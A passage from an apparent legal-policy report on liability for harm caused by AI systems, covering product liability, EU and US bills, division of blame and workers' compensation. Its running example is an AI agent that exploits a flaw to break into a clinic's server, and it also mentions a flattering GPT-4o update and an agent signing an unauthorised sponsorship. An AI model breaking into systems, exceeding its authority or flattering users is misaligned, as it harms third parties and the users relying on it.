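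Sometimes an earlier version of the same model can serve as the safer alternative design. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that it praised one who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, saying it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Anyone harmed by the update would have had an unusually simple design-defect claim, because the previous version was safer in this respect, had already served hundreds of millions of people, and cost little to restore.

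For most dangerous tendencies, claimants cannot point to a safer earlier version of the system. An older agent may be unable to break into servers only because it is worse at programming, and the developer will cite its weaker programming as a disadvantage of the older design. Claimants will usually do better to propose a change to the software around the model.

The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) took that approach. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a person to supervise it. While he was reaching for his dropped phone, the car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it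 was not designed for, and should have done more to check that they were paying attention. Neither change would have required a different driving model. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot had been on the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn. The jury assessed the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33% of them, or about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in early 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

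The verdict shows that jurors can hold a manufacturer responsible to third parties even when they think a distracted human was mostly to blame. If nobody was supervising an AI agent, jurors might well assign its developer a larger share of the blame. More than four-fifths of the award was punitive damages, which depend on how badly the defendant behaved, so a claimant who only has to prove a defect still has a strong reason to look for evidence of carelessness.

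### Garcia and the meaning of "product"

American product liability law developed around physical goods. Nobody disputed that a Tesla is a product, but courts disagree about whether software is one. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state ruled that some of their features were.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether an AI chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. Garcia could therefore sue over the app's failure to check users' ages. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeal court had reviewed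 the ruling or a jury had applied a defect test to a chatbot.

Other courts do not have to follow one trial judge's ruling. If they follow this one, its distinction between defects and ideas should help victims of AI agents more than victims of chatbots, because breaking into a server does not express an idea.

### American bills

Legislators could settle the question by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A victim could win on any of four grounds:

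- the developer was careless in designing the system
- the developer was careless about instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made about it
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it

Only the fourth ground is strict, because the developer would pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". It is unclear how much this would help claimants. The bill requires a claimant who alleges that a design made a system unreasonably dangerous to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design. The wording of that allegation fits the fourth ground, but the provision refers to the first. If courts apply the requirement to both grounds, the strict ground will often amount to negligence.

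The bill addresses the objection that nobody designs a model's weights by defining design to include the choice of training data, training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. A developer could not argue that a break-in by its system was unrelated to the design because the developer never planned it. The definition would also weaken the argument that unexpected behaviour is a manufacturing defect.

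The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for the states, would make frontier models products even when developers supply them as a service. Unlike the institute's ARCH Act, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Courts would apply their existing defect tests but also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether the developer had followed reasonable safety protocols, and how rigorously it had tested the model before release. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and if a developer failed to produce them, a court could draw conclusions against it.

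These factors would direct the jury to the testing failures that Ramakrishnan fears a design test would obscure. They would also bring the claim closer to negligence, because most of them concern what the developer did. To limit this, the bill provides that following the state of the art does not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short on these factors.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would go much further for chatbots. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would give providers a duty to ensure that the use of their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and make them liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. It would cover businesses that develop or distribute chatbots. The bill follows a model written by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. A committee advanced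 it to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, contains almost the same duty. Although both bills call chatbots products, a duty to prevent all injury makes a defect test largely unnecessary. Such a duty would raise the same problem as general strict liability for medical advice, where a model that makes fewer mistakes than doctors could still lead to more claims. Both duties also protect only users, so neither would help the clinic or its patient.

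### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Models released earlier remain under the old rules, and courts will have to decide when an updated model counts as a new product.

The directive makes software a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes software as a service and AI systems, so it should not matter that customers reach a model over the internet. The directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

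A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. This test is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to risk-utility, but it refers to any person and so avoids the difficulty in the fertilizer case. Courts must consider, among other things, the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release. They cannot find a product defective solely because a better version exists, so a claimant in the GPT-4o example would also have to show that the update was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

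An earlier European ruling could make defects in models easier to prove. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court may treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the individual device is faulty. All copies of a model have the same weights, so the clinic's patient might be able to cite break-ins by other copies as evidence of a defect.

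Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect is caused by software, an update or the lack of a safety update, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its own model normally has that control, so it is liable for dangerous updates and for failing to supply necessary ones.

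The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the claimants that it could not find important crash data, which their expert then recovered from the car's computer. A court in Europe could presume a defect if a defendant failed to disclose evidence it had.

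The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

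The most important remaining defence is the state-of-the-art defence, under which a manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer also has to keep up with new knowledge while the product remains under its control.

The defence covers dangers that nobody could discover, but not known dangers that nobody could prevent. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court applied the 1985 rules to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Later English judges have criticised parts of the decision. On its reasoning, developers would lose the defence when an agent breaks into a server, because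 the incidents of 2026 made that risk known, even if no training method could have stopped the agent. Weil thinks negligence also fails victims when nobody could have prevented a known danger.

Member states that already deny manufacturers this defence may keep doing so, but others may remove it only for specific product categories and under certain conditions. The law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, though the directive does not clearly permit this.

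By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the necessary legislation, out of 27 member states. Reed Smith counted twelve more with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. That would be more than three weeks late. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims will mostly have to rely on the old rules until their country passes a law.

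### Where product liability stops

American product liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would probably not have covered the internal OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal. Ramakrishnan also notes that it would not cover a model stolen from its developer, or staff who fail to notice that a customer is misusing a non-defective model. Negligence can apply to all of these cases.

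The European directive may cover some models that developers use only internally. It treats a company that develops a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer, and it covers a product's first commercial use in the EU even if nobody sells it. A developer that runs an unreleased agent in Dublin for its own market research is therefore probably covered. It is less clear whether an agent running in California counts as being in use in the EU when it enters a French server.

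In Europe, a developer can be liable for software it gives away, such as the free version of a commercial chatbot. But the directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. American law makes a similar distinction. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies to a company that publishes its model weights to promote its other products, but almost certainly not to one with no commercial motive. A company that publishes weights to attract customers may dispute which group it belongs to.

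Information does not count as a product even where software does. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer will probably argue that its model's mistakes are like the newspaper's. The claimant will answer that software which generates dangerous advice on request is itself defective. This dispute should not affect claims about AI agents that cause harm by acting rather than by giving advice.

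The most serious limit for the clinic is on which losses can be recovered. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. Victims can recover financial losses that follow from covered harm, such as lost wages, but not purely financial losses caused by an agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

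The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims, and its supporters want a replacement. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Parliament is divided and quotes a Green member's argument for new rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

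### The patient and the clinic

In Europe, the injured patient would have a good claim if the developer had supplied the agent commercially. A court would probably presume a defect, because collecting market data is a foreseeable use and breaking into a medical server while doing it looks like an obvious malfunction. The clinic's failure to update its server would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. An insurer that had paid for the patient's treatment could take over that part of the claim.

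In the United States, the result would depend on the state's test for a defect. If the patient has to prove that a safer design would have prevented the break-in, the chance of winning may be no better than the 36% under negligence. Under the consumer-expectations test, the patient only has to prove that the break-in was a defect and that it caused the injury. If the chances of proving these are 80% and 90%, the patient wins 72% of the time, and a lawsuit costing $600,000 is worth bringing if the injury is worth about $830,000 or more, compared with $1.7 million under negligence and $670,000 under strict liability.

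The clinic would recover nothing under the European directive if it were a company. A doctor who owned the clinic personally could sue, but not for a server and records used only for work. In the United States, the clinic could claim for physical damage to the server, but claims for cancelled appointments and overtime would face much the same rule against purely economic claims as in negligence.

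The text of the AI LEAD Act departs from the American rule by counting financial injury as harm and referring to harm to businesses in its headings. But the section that authorises lawsuits lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The clinic still could not claim its $2 million under the bill unless a court read "individual" to include a company.

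## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

Negligence, strict liability and product liability determine when compensation is owed, but not who owes it. The agent that broke into the clinic's server had a developer, a deployer and a user. Any regime must specify which of them is liable and what happens if one of them cannot pay.

### The cheapest avoider

The best-known rule for dividing liability comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier for courts to apply. The judge decides only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of precautions and act on the result. That party pays for the accidents and decides which precautions are worthwhile, a decision the judge would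 have to make under the Hand formula.

The answer for the clinic depends on what went wrong. Suppose the deployer allowed only ordinary browsing and the user asked for public data, but the model found a software flaw and exploited it. That is an alignment failure, and the developer could most easily have prevented it because nobody else can retrain the model. If the deployer gave the agent a tool for running commands on other people's computers and switched off the developer's monitoring, the deployer could have fixed that in an afternoon. If the agent warned the user that the data was behind a login and the user told it to get in anyway, the user could have prevented the break-in by telling it to stop.

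The cheapest avoider can also change with the number of deployers. Suppose that either retraining the model or restricting the agent's web access would prevent the break-ins, and that retraining would cost the developer $1 million while the restrictions would cost each deployer $5,000. The developer should bear the loss if there are 1,000 deployers, because the restrictions would cost $5 million in total, but the deployers should bear it if there are only 50, because the total would then be $250,000.

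Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, proposes a different test for AI that acts on its own judgment, in which the court weighs whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the AI's decision. This will sometimes change the answer, because a developer influences everything its model does, even when a deployer could have prevented the harm by changing one setting.

Calabresi's principle works best when one party's precautions are enough. With AI agents, the developer and the deployer often both need to take precautions, and a rule that makes only one of them liable gives the other no reason to do so. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) therefore argues that victims who never chose to deal with an AI system should have a claim against both. The deployer's share should grow with its knowledge of the agent and its limitations. A developer could then reduce its share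 by telling deployers what its tests had found. But deployers would have a reason not to read the results, unless courts also counted what they should have known.

### Collecting from more than one defendant

Under **joint and several liability**, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties without waiting for them to settle their shares. A party that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim.

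The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would apply this rule to every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. To divide the cost among them, a court would consider how much each contributed to the harm and to the defect, how close its actions were to the harm, and what information it had about the model's behaviour. A developer could avoid a manufacturer's liability by proving that somebody else altered the model unforeseeably and that this caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) would not count.

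The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. The customer who wanted market data could therefore owe all the damages if a court found that a careless instruction had helped cause the break-in. This is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which states that liability falls only on frontier developers. The federal AI LEAD Act would also allow claims against both deployers and developers, according to the law firm Leake Andersson's commentary, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

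Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability, so that each defendant pays only its own share. Florida is one of them, so in *Benavides* Tesla owed only 33% of the victims' losses, plus punitive damages.

The choice between several liability and joint and several liability matters most when a defendant is insolvent. Suppose an agent causes a $10 million loss. A court finds the deployer 70% responsible, because it did not restrict the agent's permissions, and the developer 30%. The deployer is a start-up with no assets or insurance. If each company owes only its own share, the victims collect $3 million from the developer and bear the other $7 million. Under joint and several liability, they collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer then has a $7 million contribution claim against the start-up, which cannot pay it.

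A legislature can also channel liability, which means placing all of it on one party even if others contributed. Nuclear law places it on the operator of a power station, and the ARCH Act would make frontier developers alone liable under the Act for catastrophes. The table compares these rules and includes a contract in which the deployer promises to reimburse the developer.

| Rule | Developer's final cost if both can pay | Developer's final cost if the deployer is insolvent | Victims' recovery if the deployer is insolvent |
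|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Joint and several liability | $3m | $10m | $10m |
| Joint and several liability, with the deployer's promise to reimburse | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| All liability on the developer | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| All liability on the deployer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Joint and several liability makes the developer pay more than three times its share. This can seem unfair, but somebody has to bear the start-up's $7 million, and the developer, unlike the victims, chose to do business with the start-up. If the accident has a 1% chance each year, this customer costs the developer an expected $100,000 a year instead of $30,000. The developer therefore has a reason to inspect the start-up's permissions or insist that it buy insurance. It may also stop selling to small companies, which would be a loss if most of them are careful.

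Some states compromise by dividing an insolvent party's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Suppose the deployer was 60% responsible for a $10 million loss, the developer 30%, and the victims 10% because they had not updated their software. If the deployer can pay nothing, its $6 million share is split three to one between the developer and the victims, so the developer pays $7.5 million in total and the victims bear $2.5 million.

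If the developer bears all the liability, victims do not have to work out who did what, and only one company needs insurance. But the deployer then has no legal reason to restrict its agents, unless the developer can monitor the deployer or charge it more after an accident.

### Contracts that move the cost

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else for their liability. If a deployer indemnifies a developer, victims can still sue the developer, who is protected only as far as the deployer can pay. If courts tend to blame the developer for accidents that the deployer could prevent more cheaply, an indemnity moves the cost to the deployer, as Calabresi would want. Under the Coase theorem, two well-informed companies that can bargain easily will shift the cost this way wherever the law first places it. Herbosch doubts that the theorem holds here, because a developer that cannot fully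 predict its agent's behaviour cannot fully inform a deployer about the risk.

The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. Its product liability bill would void any promise by another company in the supply chain to indemnify a frontier developer. The developer could still bring a contribution claim for the deployer's share and could still promise to indemnify its own customers.

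A developer could also raise its prices, as the provider can in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each of several competing downstream firms over the access fee. The firms then choose their own safety spending and output. In the basic version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider may spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because its safety spending benefits every firm and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

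If the law makes the provider liable as well, total safety investment rises or falls with the product of the accident cost that safety training can reduce and the profit margin. The margin here is the highest price a customer would pay minus the costs that safety training cannot remove. Suppose the reducible accident cost starts at $2 and the margin at $50, for a product of 100. If the new liability is mostly for accidents that training can prevent, the reducible cost might rise to $3 and the margin fall to $49. The product is then 147, so investment rises. If it is mostly for accidents that training cannot prevent, the reducible cost might still rise to $3 but the margin might fall to $30. The product is then 90, so investment falls.

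Safety spending stays the same if the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, so a ban on indemnities might achieve less than the institute hopes. But this result assumes that the firms could have paid. When a developer has to cover an insolvent start-up's $7 million, the law moves that cost to the developer from the victims, not from another company.

The model makes other restrictive assumptions: the firms are identical, AI lowers their costs without letting any of them drive the others out of the market, more safety data always means fewer accidents, and a liable provider can bargain with each firm over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and toxic replies and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it is better evidence about a travel company's chatbot than about an agent that breaks into servers.

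### Treating the agent as an employee

Employers must pay for torts that their employees commit in the course of the job, however carefully they hired and supervised them. Lawyers call this **vicarious liability**. It does not usually cover independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. It also does not cover an employee who has abandoned the job for what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own".

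Several scholars would extend this rule to AI, making the developer or user liable whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a human had done it. The clinic would no longer have to prove that any company was careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would largely close the gaps he calls "remedial black holes", such as the lack of any claim for money lost to a fraudulent sales agent.

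The law would still have to decide who the employer is. The House of Lords faced a similar question in *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A Liverpool harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver, under a contract that said he was the hirer's employee. The driver carelessly injured a man. The Lords held the board liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. On that reasoning, a developer that runs its own model as an agent would usually be liable for harm the agent causes, even if the contract said the agent was the deployer's.

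Ramakrishnan has several objections to vicarious liability. An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger for reasons unrelated to the party, and a court could not easily treat that as part of the job. Vicarious liability also wouldn't cover a model that a stranger has downloaded, because the model no longer acts for its developer. And it can lead a court to examine the model's conduct when it should examine the developer's. If a model invents the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible, it might count as negligent. If it repeats the claim from an unreliable database that the developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer is just as much to blame.

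Ramakrishnan's hardest question is what it means for an AI agent to be negligent. A court can often see that an agent has done something that would be an intentional tort if a human did it, such as hiring a hitman, but to judge whether the agent was careless, it needs a standard of comparison. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan cites, is among those who would compare the AI's error rate with a statistical baseline, such as the error rate of competent doctors.

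In the earlier example, a model misses a fatal disease in 10 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors miss it in 20. Once nearly all doctors rely on the model, their error rate is also about 10, so the model can never do worse than the baseline. If the court keeps the old figure of 20, the model still passes after a rival cuts the rate to four, but it fails if the court uses the rival's figure. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to decide which other models belong in the comparison. Choosing a baseline is even harder for general-purpose agents, because no human profession does the same mix of jobs.

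A defender can reply that courts already use imperfect comparisons for people, such as judging a family doctor against other family doctors rather than heart surgeons. Existing negligence claims would also remain available when the agent had behaved reasonably but the developer had not. This reply answers the mushroom example well but is less convincing on the baseline, since doctors have recognised specialties and AI models do not. But the clinic would not need a baseline, because breaking into a server is an intentional tort. A legislature could limit vicarious liability to conduct that would be intentional wrongdoing in a human, and leave mistaken diagnoses to negligence.

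### Who planned the harmful step

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) also borrows from employment law but divides responsibility according to who planned the step that caused the harm. Courts would determine who planned it from the agent's log of instructions, tool calls and approvals.

When a person controls every step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product liability applies. When the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the agent resembles an independent contractor. The user is not automatically liable for methods they neither chose nor approved, and the injured person's claim is against the developer or deployer that left the agent unrestricted. When the agent gives advice and a professional acts on it, the professional must check it, but the developer shares liability if the product's design concealed how uncertain the advice was. If the agent pursues an aim unconnected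 with anything the user asked for (a "frolic" in agency law), the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao takes one example from *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not afford it, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao does not call this a frolic, because the sponsorship was a way of reaching the goal Heyneman had set. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

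Yao's approach separates users from companies well. A customer who asks for market data should not have to pay for a break-in they could not have expected. The approach is much less helpful in separating the developer from the deployer, since Yao often names both as possible defendants without saying how to choose. The line between a bad method and a frolic could also produce odd results. If the log shows that the agent entered the clinic's server to look for prices, the break-in was a method, but if the agent had no such reason, it was a frolic and the developer is strictly liable. The clinic suffers the same loss in both cases, and the developer could have prevented it in the same ways.

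The companies also control the logs. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete, which should encourage better record-keeping. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the approach against court decisions.

### Making the agent a legal person

The law could instead make the AI agent the defendant. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* describes legal personhood as the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations, such as owning property, suing and being sued. Companies have legal personhood, so an AI would not need to be conscious to have it.

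In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The best argument for making an AI agent itself liable is that victims would have an identifiable defendant with assets. A legislature could require every agent to be registered and to hold capital or insurance. A victim could then claim against the agent without finding out which company had caused the harm. Maritime law already allows certain claims against a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship even if its owner is hard to find.

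If victims can sue only the agent, they can recover no more than its assets. Suppose each agent must hold $1 million, and one causes the $10 million loss. Then $9 million of the victims' losses would go uncompensated. The developer would also have little reason to prevent accidents costing more than $1 million, and losing money might not deter the agent.

Businesses have used separate legal persons to limit their liability before. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The alleged owner of the business had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with only two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per taxi. New York's highest court held that the corporation's inability to pay the full damages was not enough to make him personally liable. If AI agents were legal persons, a developer could limit its liability in the same way, with each copy of its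 model as a separate legal person.

A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, as would the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. A legislature could instead grant personhood and keep the developer and deployer fully liable alongside the agent, but then the agent's personhood would add little. Requiring the companies to carry insurance would help victims just as much.

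## Workers' compensation: premiums that follow the accident record

American law requires nearly every employer to carry insurance for injuries to its workers. Most states adopted this system, workers' compensation, in the 1910s, so there is a century of evidence on whether companies still prevent accidents when their workers cannot sue them for negligence.

### The bargain of the 1910s

Before workers' compensation laws, a worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove that the employer was negligent to be compensated. Even then, the employer owed nothing if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, a fellow worker had caused the accident, or the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that families of workers killed on the job received an average of only about half a year's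 earnings, counting the many families that got nothing. Lawyers in such cases kept between 20% and 50% of the payment.

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, under which the employer pays for any injury that arises from the job, whoever caused it, and the worker gives up the right to sue the employer. A schedule in the statute, rather than a jury, sets the amount. New Jersey's law of 1911, which many states copied, gave a widow with two children 45% of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks. At the average wage, that was worth about two and a half years' income. In Wisconsin, injured workers received about 25 cents for every $100 of payroll in 1906, and 82 cents in 1913, after the state adopted workers' compensation.

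Many employers supported the laws. According to *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900-1930* (Fishback and Kantor, 1998), employers expected less uncertainty and lower administrative costs, and they could recover part of the expense by paying lower wages. By one estimate, hourly pay in coal mining fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, enough to cover employers' whole insurance bill. In the unionised building trades, however, wages barely moved.

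In *How Minnesota adopted workers' compensation*, Kantor calls the new system "a form of shared strict liability". The liability is shared because the employer pays only part of the loss.

### From injury to payment

In a hypothetical case, a press crushes the hand of a factory worker in Mississippi who earns $1,500 a week. The worker reports the injury to the employer, which reports it to its insurer. A doctor decides what treatment the worker needs and when they can return to work. In Texas, this "treating doctor" controls access to both medical care and cash benefits (Cabral and Dillender, 2023, *The Impact of Benefit Generosity on Workers' Compensation Claims*). The insurer pays the medical bills in full and replaces part of the lost wages. If the hand never fully recovers, the worker also gets a payment for the permanent impairment.

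The insurer may dispute whether the injury happened at work or how serious it is, and a state agency or specialist judge usually settles the matter. Nobody has to establish whether the press should have had a guard. This makes the claim quick and cheap, but it also means the employer never has to explain why there was none.

The worker still bears much of the loss. Most states replace two-thirds of earlier wages, up to a weekly maximum that in 2023 ranged from $551 in Mississippi to $2,081 in Iowa. A Mississippi worker who earned $1,500 a week would get $1,000 a week without the maximum. With it, the worker receives $5,510 over ten weeks in place of $15,000 in wages, though the benefits are tax-free. *Revisiting Incentive Effects in Workers' Compensation* (Bronchetti and McInerney, 2012) also describes a waiting period of three to seven days. The insurer pays for those days only if the absence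 lasts long enough, usually a few weeks. Workers receive nothing for pain or distress, and no punitive damages.

The worker can still bring a product liability claim against the press's manufacturer, which therefore has a reason to make safer presses.

### Pricing the employer's record

If every factory paid the same premium per worker, an employer would save nothing on insurance by fitting a guard. Experience rating, which sets an insured party's premium by its own record of claims, restores the incentive. The insurer starts with a standard premium based on the employer's payroll and type of work, and multiplies it by a factor. In simplified form, the calculation is:

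premium = standard premium × [Z × (actual losses / expected losses) + (1 − Z)]

Expected losses are what an average employer of the same size and type would have cost the insurer. Z, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight the insurer gives to the employer's own record. If an employer's actual losses are 60% of expected losses and Z is 0.2, the factor is 0.92, so a $100,000 premium falls to $92,000. If Z is 0.8, the factor is 0.68 and the premium falls to $68,000.

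Z is also roughly the share of each accident's cost that the employer ends up paying. A firm might have expected losses of $100,000 a year and, ignoring the insurer's own costs, a standard premium of the same amount. The calculation normally covers three years of losses, so one extra claim of $30,000 raises the ratio of actual to expected losses by 0.1. With a Z of 0.8, the premium rises by $8,000 a year for three years, or $24,000 in all. With a Z of 0.2, it rises by only $6,000 in all. A $20,000 guard that would prevent the accident therefore saves the firm money only at the higher Z.

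Small firms get a low Z because their records depend heavily on luck. If 2% of workers get hurt each year, a firm with ten workers has a 55% chance of going three years without an injury. A firm of the same size that is twice as dangerous still has a 29% chance, so the insurer can learn little from a clean record. A firm with 5,000 workers would expect about 300 injuries in that time, and luck could not plausibly explain 600. Giving a small firm's record full weight would also defeat the purpose of insurance, because one bad accident could multiply its premium many times over.

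Insurers in most states use a more complicated formula. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates the ratings, and its guide *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that the number of accidents predicts future costs better than the size of any one of them. Whether a fall kills someone or bruises them is largely chance. In most states the first $18,000 of each claim therefore counts for more than the rest, and an employer with ten claims of $5,000 gets a much worse rating than one with a single claim of $50,000. Each state also caps how much of a claim counts. In the guide's example the cap is $250,000, so a $500,000 injury affects the rating no more than a $250,000 one.

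Accidents also affect premiums only after a delay. An employer's rating for 2021 was typically based on policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, because insurers need time to find out what recent injuries will cost.

### Deaths at work

Deaths are the best measure of safety at work because they are hard to invent or conceal, whereas a worker can exaggerate a sore back. Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a national household survey from 1982 with new federal data on deaths at work to examine how death rates varied with benefits. They estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. They argued that higher benefits raise the premiums of dangerous employers, which then do more to prevent accidents, and that this outweighs any carelessness the benefits encourage among workers.

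In *Job Safety*, Viscusi later put the figure at 27%. He added that this assumes neither lawsuits nor higher wages for dangerous work would replace workers' compensation. The estimate therefore compares experience-rated insurance with no liability, rather than with negligence. It is also an extrapolation, because every state had a scheme by 1982 and the data could show only the effects of somewhat higher or lower benefits.

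Historical studies directly compare workers' compensation with negligence by following death rates as states switched from one to the other. Fishback and Kantor review these studies and find that the results differ between industries. James Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in 26 states between 1900 and 1940, and found that they declined under workers' compensation. When David Buffum reanalysed the data with more controls, in some versions the decline was smaller and could have been due to chance.

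Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate in coal mining, according to Fishback's study of the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, which controlled for safety regulations, strikes, coal prices and the use of cutting machines. Buffum found a 19% increase using his own sample. Better reporting of deaths may explain some of this, but Fishback and Kantor think miners' behaviour explains more. Miners were paid by the ton, so a miner who finished loading a car before propping up the roof earned more but ran a greater risk of a roof fall. A miner hurt that way would probably have received nothing under negligence law because of his own carelessness, but he received benefits under workers' compensation regardless.

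Mine owners had a reason to prevent roof falls, but paying the claims cost less than keeping supervisors constantly walking to remote parts of the mine. In a factory, a foreman could watch sixty men from a catwalk, and a blade guard worked whether or not anyone was careful. Making the employer pay thus seems to have reduced deaths where the employer was the cheapest avoider, in Calabresi's sense, and increased them where the worker was.

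### Injuries and claims

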